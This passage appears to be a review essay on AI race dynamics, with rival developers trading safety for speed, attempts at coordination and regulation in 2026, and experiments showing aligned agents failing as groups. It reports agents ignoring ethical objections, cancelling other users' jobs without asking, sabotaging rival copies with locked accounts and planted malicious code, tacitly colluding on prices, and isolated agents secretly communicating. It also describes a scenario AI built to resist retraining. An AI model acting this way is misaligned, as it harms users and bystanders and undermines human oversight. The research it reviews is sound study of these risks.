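Rivals would have little reason to sabotage each other's AI projects if a careful competitor could keep up with a reckless one. Christiano thinks a careful competitor could nearly keep up, provided people know how to align AI. Critch and Krueger think caution puts competitors at such a disadvantage that they will keep giving up control unless they agree not to. So the dispute depends on how large a disadvantage it is to keep people in charge, and on whether rivals can agree to accept it.

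### What it costs to keep people

In the 2021 discussion with Critch, Christiano gave an example in which everyone else saves and invests 99 percent of their income, while you save 95 percent and spend the rest on living well. He said your share of the world would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

This was a rough figure, and the exact one is kinder to his argument. If growth is proportional to saving, your wealth grows 95/99 as fast as everyone else's, or about 4 percent more slowly. While theirs grows 10,000-fold, yours grows by a factor of

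10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900.

You would keep about 69 percent of your original share and be almost 7,000 times richer than when you started. You would lose half your share if you saved only about 91.5 percent.

The same sum works for anything else that slows your growth, such as stopping to consult people before each decision.

| How much more slowly you grow | Share you keep once the others have grown 10,000-fold |
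|---|---|
| 4 percent (Christiano's example) | 69 percent |
| 10 percent | 40 percent |
| 25 percent | 10 percent |
| 50 percent | 1 percent |

Only the amount the others grow matters here, however long it takes them. At 3 percent a year, 10,000-fold growth takes about 310 years. If AI doubled the economy every year, it would take about 13 years, leaving little time to notice that you are falling behind.

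Christiano expects the real cost to be at or below the figures near the top of the table. Greenblatt made a similar point in 2025, saying that feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of world output today and that this share would fall as the economy grew. Another participant objected that food is too low a standard, and that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take roughly all of today's output. Even that would be only 0.01 percent of an economy 10,000 times as large. The hard part is the period before that growth, when the land and energy that support one person could support several AI workers instead.

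Christiano's example assumes that property is secure and that nobody starts a war. He said competition would most obviously do harm through insecure property, for instance in a race to colonise space, or through a war between countries that save a lot and countries that save less. Taxes also move far more than four percent of income from people who save a lot to people who save little. Countries with low taxes might pull ahead, but he thought this would happen more slowly than wars transfer wealth.

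The example also assumes a low alignment tax. If a company that used aligned AI grew 25 percent more slowly than one that didn't, it would end up with a tenth of its original share. Christiano accepted this, and thought the kind of competition Critch described was too weak to matter unless alignment turned out to be hard.

Critch worried about the early years, when several powers are racing and those that care only about power might quickly outgrow the rest. He thought the main burden would be coordination, because competitors would have to find each other, negotiate and keep their agreements while still racing.

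### A contest that only one team survives

In 2025, Krueger described a much harsher contest. Two teams, A and B, each consist of people and an AI system. Every week, each team decides whether its people will stay in charge for the next week, and at the end of the week only the more powerful team survives. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. The people in B ask their AI to do the same for B, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A will survive, but that its people will no longer be running it.

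In this model, B is gone after a week if the condition slows it down even slightly, whereas in Christiano's example it would still have 69 percent of its share after enormous growth. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive.

Whether competition forces people to hand over control depends on what is competing. Companies do go bankrupt. Another participant imagined a company that spends $5,000 a month on one person and another $5,000 on five AI workers, each able to do a person's job. Its competitor spends the whole $10,000 on ten AI workers. Investors prefer the competitor because it gets ten workers for the same money instead of six, and the first company fails. But this example shows people losing their jobs, not control. The competitor's shareholders may be people too, and the first company's shareholders can sell their shares and buy into the competitor. Countries rarely disappear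 just because they grow slowly, although a much stronger neighbour might conquer them.

Greenblatt also suggested that B's people could instead ask their AI to make *them* as powerful as possible, since people who want power usually want it for themselves. An aligned AI could then gather resources in the same way as A's and let its people decide later how to use them. Researchers call the general idea strategy-stealing, because people with aligned AI copy whatever strategy an unaligned AI would use. On this view, B's people don't need an agreement with A, as long as they are selfish enough not to give their power away.

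He then worked through a numerical example of a more realistic race between two AI companies. Company A only wants its AI to have power, while company B wants people to keep power. B may be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every gap in that range equally likely, and the winner takes everything.

If researchers have already solved alignment, B has almost a 50 percent chance of winning. If they haven't, B might stop for a month to work on safety, with a 50 percent chance of success. It then stays ahead only if its lead was more than one month, which is true in two months of the six-month range of possible leads. Its chance of winning with an aligned system is therefore 2/6 × 1/2, or one sixth. Greenblatt thought losing this way would be a failure of alignment, and a poor fit for the slow process in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

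A month's delay matters so much because the winner takes everything. If both companies survived in an economy that doubled every year, the delay would leave B only about 6 percent smaller than without it. But Krueger expects safety to put companies at a disadvantage repeatedly. If B had to stop for a month with each new generation of AI, three generations would use up even the largest lead.

Krueger also doubts that selfishness will keep people from giving up control. Leaders who care most about surviving the next few months may feel powerful while they hand over one decision after another. He sees ideologies emerging that welcome an arms race or even an AI takeover, and expects competition to favour their believers. This fairly describes some leaders, but humanity as a whole would lose control only if nearly everyone with power made the same mistake. Those who didn't could use their own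 AI to keep what they had.

### A change too small to stop

Critch tells a story of two rival cultures, A and B, to show how even leaders who want to keep control could lose it. An efficiency-minded subculture of A, called A′, makes A more productive, and B copies it to keep up. Each change is too small to make leaders meet and regulate it.

Christiano asked why A′ would pull ahead, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest now to have more influence later. Critch answered that the easiest way for B to gain influence would often be to invest in A′ or imitate it. Organisations like A′ would then multiply. They could cooperate easily because they share a simple goal, and they would have a reason to hide from B that they were taking over. Christiano agreed that A′ would have an advantage once such organisations were common. He thought this explained how its lead would grow,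 but he still wanted to know how A′ would get that lead.

He also did not see why the productive parts of rival cultures would cooperate so well. A firm that lets everyone use its infrastructure would lose out, as would a widget maker that gives away its methods or a monopoly that charges other automated firms only what its goods cost to make. Competition selects against generosity, so automated firms would have to bargain over every favour, as people do.

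Critch thought the firms might be better at bargaining, because the parts of an organisation that make deals fastest would also be those that care least about people. Each part could serve its own owners well enough for them to keep it running, while the companies together worked against humanity. This is possible, but it still requires A′ to have some advantage over people who want to be rich and stay alive. The most plausible advantage is the time A′ saves by not consulting anybody. If so, how fast A′ grows depends on how much time consulting people takes, and Christiano and Krueger disagree about that.

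### How safe a system must be before release

Competition might also lead companies to release AI too early. In 2021 Critch and Christiano argued again about whether companies release a system as soon as it is reliable enough.

Christiano pointed out that the Production Web seems to contradict Critch's view. The companies in that story adopt less aligned systems because those systems are more capable. They would be unlikely to do this if reliability mattered to them as much as Critch believed.

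Critch replied to this objection that companies want only enough reliability to protect their own competitive position. Once every company's systems were that reliable, he argued, nothing would then stop the race.

If Critch is right, governments could make released systems safer by passing a law that raises the threshold for everyone. But he accepted that, for any given release date, having better alignment methods by then would be good.

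The two men left the question open, partly because so much about companies' plans and standards is confidential. Recent events don't settle it either. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. The company may have traded some speed for safety, as Christiano would expect, or it may have been waiting to reach a threshold.

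### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The first team to finish wins, and if its AI is unsafe, everyone suffers the same disaster. The model has these variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ.
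- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI will be safe if it wins.
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds losing to another team.

The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking no precautions gives a team a lead of 1 over an equally skilled team that takes every precaution. Skill usually decides the race if μ is large, and recklessness does if μ is small. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, so when the enmity e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

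Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same safety level,

s = μ/(ne),

or full safety if this comes to more than 1. If μ is 3 and enmity is 1, two teams choose full safety, because 3/2 is more than 1. Five teams choose 3/5, so the risk of disaster is 40 percent. If the five teams disliked each other less and e were 0.6, they would be completely safe again.

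Information changes the risk too. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 3 and enmity is 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 40 percent |
| Only their own | 15 percent | 50 percent |
| Everyone's | 30 percent | 54 percent |

When every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up could overtake it by dropping all precautions. Teams that don't know how close the race is can't cut their precautions so precisely. This complicates efforts to end a race by treaty, since inspectors would have to find out how far each project had got.

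Adding a team does not always increase the risk. If each team knows only its own capability and enmity between teams is low, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of many teams will probably be skilled enough to be more cautious and still compete.

The model supports Critch and Krueger on one point, that teams can knowingly make a disaster more likely even though all of them would hate it. But it assumes that the winner takes everything, as Krueger's model does, and that the teams can't make a deal. The teams also choose their safety levels only once, so none of them can see a rival being careful and respond in kind.

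### Whether a few powers could make a deal

Shulman, who co-wrote that paper, was fairly optimistic about deals in his 2021 exchange with Critch. He pointed out that a few governments hold most of the power that matters. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China's was more than $14 trillion. He put the world's at more than $130 trillion. Together, China and the US-allied group had over 40 percent of the world economy, and he thought their share of the AI and computing industries was even larger.

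His argument has roughly these steps:

1. If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI will not lie to it about a coming catastrophe, its leaders will learn that uncontrolled competition would probably kill them along with everyone else.
2. Within each country, AI advisers can help the government spot and stop a company that tries to overthrow it.
3. Between countries, only a handful of powers have to agree, and together they can force everyone else to slow down.
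4. These powers are far enough ahead of smaller ones to pay a large alignment tax and stay ahead.

Shulman observed that powerful governments have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than the danger from AI. He compared that danger to nuclear war, which leaders avoid because they would die in it themselves, whereas slowing climate change depends much more on their concern for other people. But he said the situation could change if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

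Critch told the story of the two cultures partly in reply to this argument. A danger that grows slowly may never prompt leaders to meet and make their deal. An honest AI adviser should be good at noticing slow trends, so leaders would probably hear about the danger. They are less certain to treat it as an emergency, since governments have had accurate forecasts of climate change for decades but have been slow to act.

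*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, suggests how two rivals could make a deal last. The American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce a treaty. Consensus-1 puts enforcement ahead of any later orders or attempts to retrain it, so neither country has to fear that the other will abandon the treaty once it is stronger.

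One reader of Ammann's essay cited this treaty as evidence that coordination would be fairly easy once people had solved alignment. But *AI 2027* is a scenario, and Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose to make coordination easy in it. The outcome also depends on who designs the new AI. In the ending where both countries' systems are misaligned, the treaty is a sham because Consensus-1 serves the two systems that built it, and humanity does not survive. In *Rogue Replication*, a later variant, aligned systems advise both governments to build Consensus-1, and the world flourishes. So a treaty AI might solve the coordination problem, but only for people who have already solved alignment. They would also have to get the terms right the first time, because nobody could easily change them.

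Shulman thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. At that stage nobody has a superintelligent adviser to trust, so leaders have to reach agreements by themselves, as several groups tried to do in 2026.

### Company leaders ask for limits

In July 2026, senior staff at the largest AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). In a statement that month, staff acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Critch's imaginary boards were in the same position, and each wished the others would stop.

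On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked AI companies to give embedded outside evaluators about as much access as employees have. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Shulman seems to have been right that a small number of parties can find common ground quickly.

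Six days later, four people who pay for chatbot subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They accuse the companies of breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to compete less (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They say a joint slowdown would reduce the value of what customers pay for. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

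If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies face the same choice as developers A and B near the start. The law would let each company be careful alone, and get 0 when the other rushes, but would forbid them to agree to be careful together. Critch mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle in 2021. Amodei also saw the problem, and suggested that the government mediate discussions of such agreements or at least enable them. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, shares the fear that AI could escape human control and kill everyone, but he thinks private agreements between profit-seeking companies make this more likely.

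On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its promises risks embarrassment, but the accord does little to change what rival companies gain by rushing.

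On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and control the pace of the most advanced systems. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. In Greenblatt's example, where no company leads by more than three months, a company that waited 90 days alone would lose even the largest possible lead. If all the companies waited, their relative positions would not change. Amodei wants the rule to be law because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it".

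He still opposes stopping altogether, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. One reason is that he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Leaders in those states could reason the same way about the United States, and if both sides do, neither will stop.

Amodei also argues that competition can make AI safer, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. This is a counterexample to the idea that competition always rewards carelessness, though it rests on his own account of his company. The approach probably works best for practices that hurt a company less than losing good staff would. A long delay would hurt a company much more, and for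 that he relies on the law.

On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Christiano and Greenblatt would presumably answer that a perfectly aligned AI would explain what it could and leave the important choices to people.

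Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, thought OpenAI's principles effectively set no limits. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. Rules with high fixed costs often do favour large companies, even if Amodei is completely sincere. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported little enthusiasm for his proposals outside Anthropic. Eleven weeks after his first essay, the United States had passed no new laws on the subject.

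### What governments have done so far

Shulman's argument depends mainly on the United States and China, because no other country could force either of them to slow down. Amodei approves of the steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help prevent a war that starts with a malfunction, as in Critch's stories, but it wouldn't slow either side's AI development.

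In late November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the idea. Nearly everyone can accept this principle, including Krueger's team A in its first week. A pact would have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, and how other countries would find out if people had stopped making them.

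## Whether well-behaved AI agents make a well-behaved group

Laws and treaties would be less urgent if aligned AI systems reliably worked well together. Christiano and Greenblatt expect such systems to avoid the worst outcomes, because each would warn its user in time. Other researchers argue that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of AI agents can behave badly even if every agent in it is aligned. They can now cite experiments with groups of language models that use tools and carry out long tasks on their own.

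### What the claim means

Good behavior by each AI agent does not logically guarantee good behavior by the group. Two developers who both rush get a payoff of 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if neither rushed, and the result would be the same if perfectly obedient AI systems made the choice for them. The useful questions are therefore how often real agents fail as a group, how badly, and why.

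The answers depend on what "aligned" means, as they did in the dispute over the Production Web. An agent follows its specification if it obeys its instructions and its developer's rules, and it wants what its user wants if it also pursues the purpose behind those instructions. Suppose several agents write a program for a hospital, and one correctly writes the part that reads patients' ages. It notices that the finished program sends dying patients home, but says nothing because another agent wrote the code that does this. It has followed its specification, but it doesn't want what the hospital wants.

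It is unsurprising that a group of agents can do harm even when each follows its specification, because instructions have gaps, including gaps between one agent's job and the next. Christiano uses "alignment" in a more demanding sense, in which agents want what their users want, so only failures among agents of that kind would count against his view.

### Trained alone, released among others

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems book restaurant tables, and each has learned to make phantom bookings to confirm more seats for its users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices because demand looks high. The restaurants end up fully booked but with empty tables, and hundreds of people go without dinner,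 even though every system has done well by its own objective.

This example involves both kinds of alignment. A diner wants to eat, and a confirmed seat is only a rough measure of that, so a system aligned with its users' interests might have foreseen the problem. But all three companies had to stop making phantom bookings together, because a company that stopped alone would have lost tables to the other two, and its users would have been even less likely to eat.

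Trivedi and colleagues blame the way developers build AI. "Solipsistic" refers to the idea that only one's own mind exists, and they think developers train and test systems as if nobody else in the world would react to them. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions the agent can take.
- P gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state.
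- R is the reward for each step.
- γ is how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions. In this model, P and R do not depend on π. Once people start using the system, however, other people, companies and machines adapt to it, so P becomes P_π, which does depend on the policy. The problem is then a Markov game, in which several players choose policies and each player's results depend on what the others do.

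Suppose restaurants have always released cancelled tables at five o'clock. A booking system learns to request tables at exactly that time, and in tests it finds one for 90 percent of its users. After its release, rivals copy the strategy and restaurants begin to auction the tables, so its success rate drops to 40 percent. Trivedi and colleagues call this kind of difference the train-test-deploy gap. They call such a strategy self-undermining because the harder a system exploits a pattern, the sooner others change it.

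Trivedi and colleagues put cooperation before alignment for a related reason. Alignment research asks what a system's objective should be. But agents with the same objectives can often settle into any of several stable patterns, some much better than others, and the objectives don't determine which one. By cooperation, they mean the process by which a society chooses good patterns and avoids bad ones. They don't expect competition to produce cooperation automatically. Competition tends to produce it when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can lose their reputations, but AI agents are often anonymous, and a company can retrain one or release it under another name.

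Trivedi and colleagues dispute the idea that a very capable system could simply predict how everyone will react. They argue that there are no past data on how people behave around a system that has never existed, that people also react to predictions about them, and that there are too many combinations to work through. They add that even a perfect forecaster would need people's consent before imposing its solution. These are good reasons to doubt that one system could plan for everyone, but Greenblatt's AI adviser has an easier job, since it only has to notice that phantom bookings are backfiring and propose that the companies stop.

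Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues generally that aligning each model is enough for safety only if the alignment survives when the models interact. If developers also have to align the group, it has not survived. The same problem returns when the group deals with other groups, people and institutions, so somebody has to establish alignment again at every level.

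That is a good argument against declaring models safe after testing them only one at a time. It is a weaker argument against working on single/single alignment, since people who test whole groups of AI systems would still want each system to be aligned. How much weaker depends on what goes wrong when individually aligned systems interact.

### Agents that follow the majority

The simplest experiments concern opinions. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on groups of 50 agents that all ran on the same language model. Each agent started with one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it every other agent's opinion, and asked which opinion it supported. They tested nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

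Groups of agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B consistently came to favour "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When 90 percent of the agents started out favouring biological sex classification, nearly every group kept that position. But on energy, the groups always came to favour renewables, even when almost all the agents started out favouring fossil fuels.

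One formula describes nearly all the models. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to 1 if everyone holds the first. β is how strongly the agent follows the majority, h is the agent's own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

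Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first opinion 60 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of the group holds that opinion, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses it 6 percent of the time. Because that is below 10 percent, support shrinks further and the group gets stuck on the second opinion. If h were 0.5 instead, the agent would choose the first opinion 23 percent of the time, so support would grow and the group would recover.

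About 60 percent of the opinion pairs could trap a group running on Gemini in this way, and about 30 percent could trap one running on ChatGPT. Outsiders can exploit this by temporarily adding agents that never change their minds. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 such agents to a group of 50, the group's view on the gender question reversed and stayed reversed after the added agents left. On the energy question, even 225 of these agents had no lasting effect.

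De Marzo and colleagues count a group as misaligned if it settles on the opposite opinion from the one it would have reached had it started evenly split. This is a very weak sense of "misaligned", because no user had asked for either opinion. The experiment shows that testing agents one at a time may not predict what a group of them will think, but it doesn't show that any agent failed its user.

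Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents had to make a decision with a right answer, such as whom to hire. The information all four started with pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also had information the others lacked. A single agent with all the information was nearly always right. Groups running on the most capable model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups running on the other Claude models did so only 17 to 36 percent of the time. The agents in each group all had the goal of choosing correctly, so the failures look like incompetence, which better models may fix.

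### Teams that work for one client

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same jobs to single agents and to teams. Ten jobs were consulting requests based on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams served the clients' business goals better but behaved less ethically. On an ethics scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' consulting proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72.

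Some agents in the consulting teams raised ethical objections by email. Their colleagues ignored these emails and later stopped writing to the agents who had objected. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

A newer model, Opus 4.5, almost closed the gap in consulting and in one of the two software projects, but not the other. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, though one of them scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. These results gave defenders of single/single alignment some reason to hope that better training of individual models would solve the problem.

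Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested that hope on five Claude models. Each team had eight coders and a manager that divided the work into eight parts. In one task, they wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14, so the agents had to choose between staying within budget and saving more patients.

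Teams chose to save money much more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So a developer can't predict how a team of a model's copies will behave on one task from the model's general ability or its results on another task.

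Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists observe when bystanders each assume that someone else will call an ambulance. They had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real patient records, less likely to discover that it harmed patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher when the runs compared were alike in these three respects. In the news task, these behaviours explained much less of the gap.

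### Agents with different users

The sepsis coders all worked for the same client. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied what happens when every user has a separate agent. In 77 scenarios with up to five models, they compared teams of these agents (multi/multi delegation, in Critch and Krueger's terms) with a single coordinator that served all the users (multi/single). The table shows some of their results for Claude Opus 5.

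| What the users share | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|
| A computing budget for research jobs | 64 percent of the best possible value | 30 percent |
| Machines that test software before a release | 92 percent of the best possible value | 81 percent |
| A clinic's calendar, when the facts about each patient arrive in several calls | 85 percent of urgent cases handled properly | 70 percent |

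The agents in these teams could send each other messages. When agents sharing the computing budget could not communicate, they achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value.

Larger groups did worse. When four researchers shared the computing budget, 66 percent of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 took any action during the run. With sixteen researchers, only 10 percent did. Several times per run, agents running on OpenAI's models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without asking. Agents running on Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than runs without it.

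In another set of scenarios, agents made a group order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did. In at least 94 percent of the teams' completed orders, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. When ordering, however, that agent had the message in front of it only 47 to 67 percent of the time, so much of the failure had nothing to do with anyone's aims.

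Agents can sabotage each other when their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The copies soon assumed somebody was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's processes and planted malicious code disguised as a rival's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, but 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some truces, the agents compared which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up what their own users had asked for. The users would probably have preferred this to sabotage, but an agent that strictly followed its instructions could not have given up its task.

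### Prices, queues and roads

Pricing is the clearest case in which agents serve their users well and the group still does harm. Sellers collude tacitly when they keep prices high by watching each other, without making an agreement. Suppose two shops buy a product for $10 and sell it for $14, and each sells 50 a week, earning $200. If one shop cut its price to $13, it would take all the customers and earn $300 that week. But if its rival then cut its own price to $10, neither shop would earn anything in the following weeks. Two weeks at $14 bring in $400, so even a fairly impatient shop does better by keeping its price at $14.

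Anthropic put three to eight agents in a game of this kind and told each to maximise its own profit. Agents that could talk privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no way to talk matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reviews similar experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which small changes to the agents' instructions greatly changed how much prices rose. Prices went up when the researchers planted worries about price wars in the agents' reasoning.

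Simpler software seems to have done the same in real markets. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), profit margins rose by about 36 percent at German petrol stations with one or two local competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that in places with two stations, margins rose if both had adopted the software but not if only one had. It also notes that collusion is harder to keep up among many firms, both in theory and in laboratory experiments with people. Differences between the agents also weaken collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were lower when one agent cared only about immediate profit or had less data than the other, though they stayed above the competitive level.

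These agents gave their owners what they wanted by overcharging customers. This shows that alignment with users does not protect outsiders, but Christiano's side never claimed that it did. The case also differs greatly from the Production Web, since overcharged customers can still complain to a regulator.

Shared resources cause a different problem because the agents behave alike. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They sent up to 30 requests a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which people and agents chose between roads after receiving the same information. If they had split equally between the roads, each journey would have taken 60 minutes. In groups with a high proportion of agents, people averaged 44 minutes and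 agents 80. One driver can sensibly avoid a road that everybody has just heard about, but if all the drivers reason this way, they crowd onto the other one.

Copies of one model may need a way to act differently from each other. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of agents choosing between two options. In all 24 runs in which agents running on one model saw a record of an earlier success, every agent chose option A, and the group completed six jobs. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number and a rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22, or about two in nine, to option B and the rest to A. If every agent had followed the rule, the group would have completed about 7.5 jobs on average.

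### Which remedies worked

Remedies that suited one kind of failure often did little for another.

| Setting | What went wrong | What helped | What did not help reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis program | Coders left the patients' safety to others | A safety lead together with a written safety document | Reviewing each other's work, or a group chat |
| Shared computing budget | Nobody decided which jobs mattered most | A lead whose instructions were to rank jobs by value | Messages, which helped only partly |
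| Clinic | Agents put urgent patients off | Firm instructions to book them the same day | Messages between agents |
| Group orders | Agents ordered before they had read their messages | Software that blocks an order until the agent has read them | Allowing only a lead to place the order |

In the sepsis task, the manager named one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. This alone worked for three of the five models. Srinivasan and colleagues got the most reliable results when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The written requirements did not make agents test the program more often, but seem to have made them more cautious about their own parts.

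At the clinic, firm instructions raised the success rate of the Opus 5 teams from about 70 to 95 percent. The coordinator reached 84 percent, but apparently without those instructions. Paliskara and colleagues reran the group orders that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 46 percent of plain reruns, and in 73 percent when orders were blocked until the agent had read its messages.

A lead or a blocking rule requires someone with authority over all the agents. A company usually has that authority over its own agents, but rival companies and countries don't have it over each other. They would first have to agree on a lead, which is the kind of deal that Critch's boards failed to reach. Telling the agents to behave may not be enough either. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which system-enforced rules reduced collusion between language models,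 while bans in the models' instructions could fail when collusion was advantageous.

### Ordinary misalignment, incompetence or something else

Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites establishes that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, and the other experiments don't establish this either. A defender of single/single alignment can therefore attribute each failure to a flaw in an individual agent. On this view, a coder that sees a program harming patients and keeps quiet doesn't care enough about what its client wants. An agent that plants malicious code is misaligned by almost anyone's standard. An agent that orders dinner before reading its messages is careless or has poor software.

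Cases outside designed experiments are no easier to interpret. In August 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, offers two overlapping explanations for what the agents did next. Contact with the others may have made each agent worse, or the group may have been less aligned than its members. He also points out that an agent would probably not have found the others unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, which fits the view that well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group.

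But this defence is too easy if every bad result counts as proof that some agent was misaligned, because then no experiment could show that aligned agents had failed together. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If transformers later did terrible harm, someone judging by results would have to call that system misaligned, although it had done just what its users wanted. He thinks we should decide in advance what counts as aligned.

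The sepsis coders are the hardest case for the defender. They kept to their assigned parts, which is often what developers want, because an agent that goes beyond its task can do a lot of damage. So the restraint that makes one agent safer may make a team of such agents more dangerous. The agents would need good judgement about when to step in, not just training to do it more often, and perhaps a colleague whose job is to step in.

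### An experiment that could tell the readings apart

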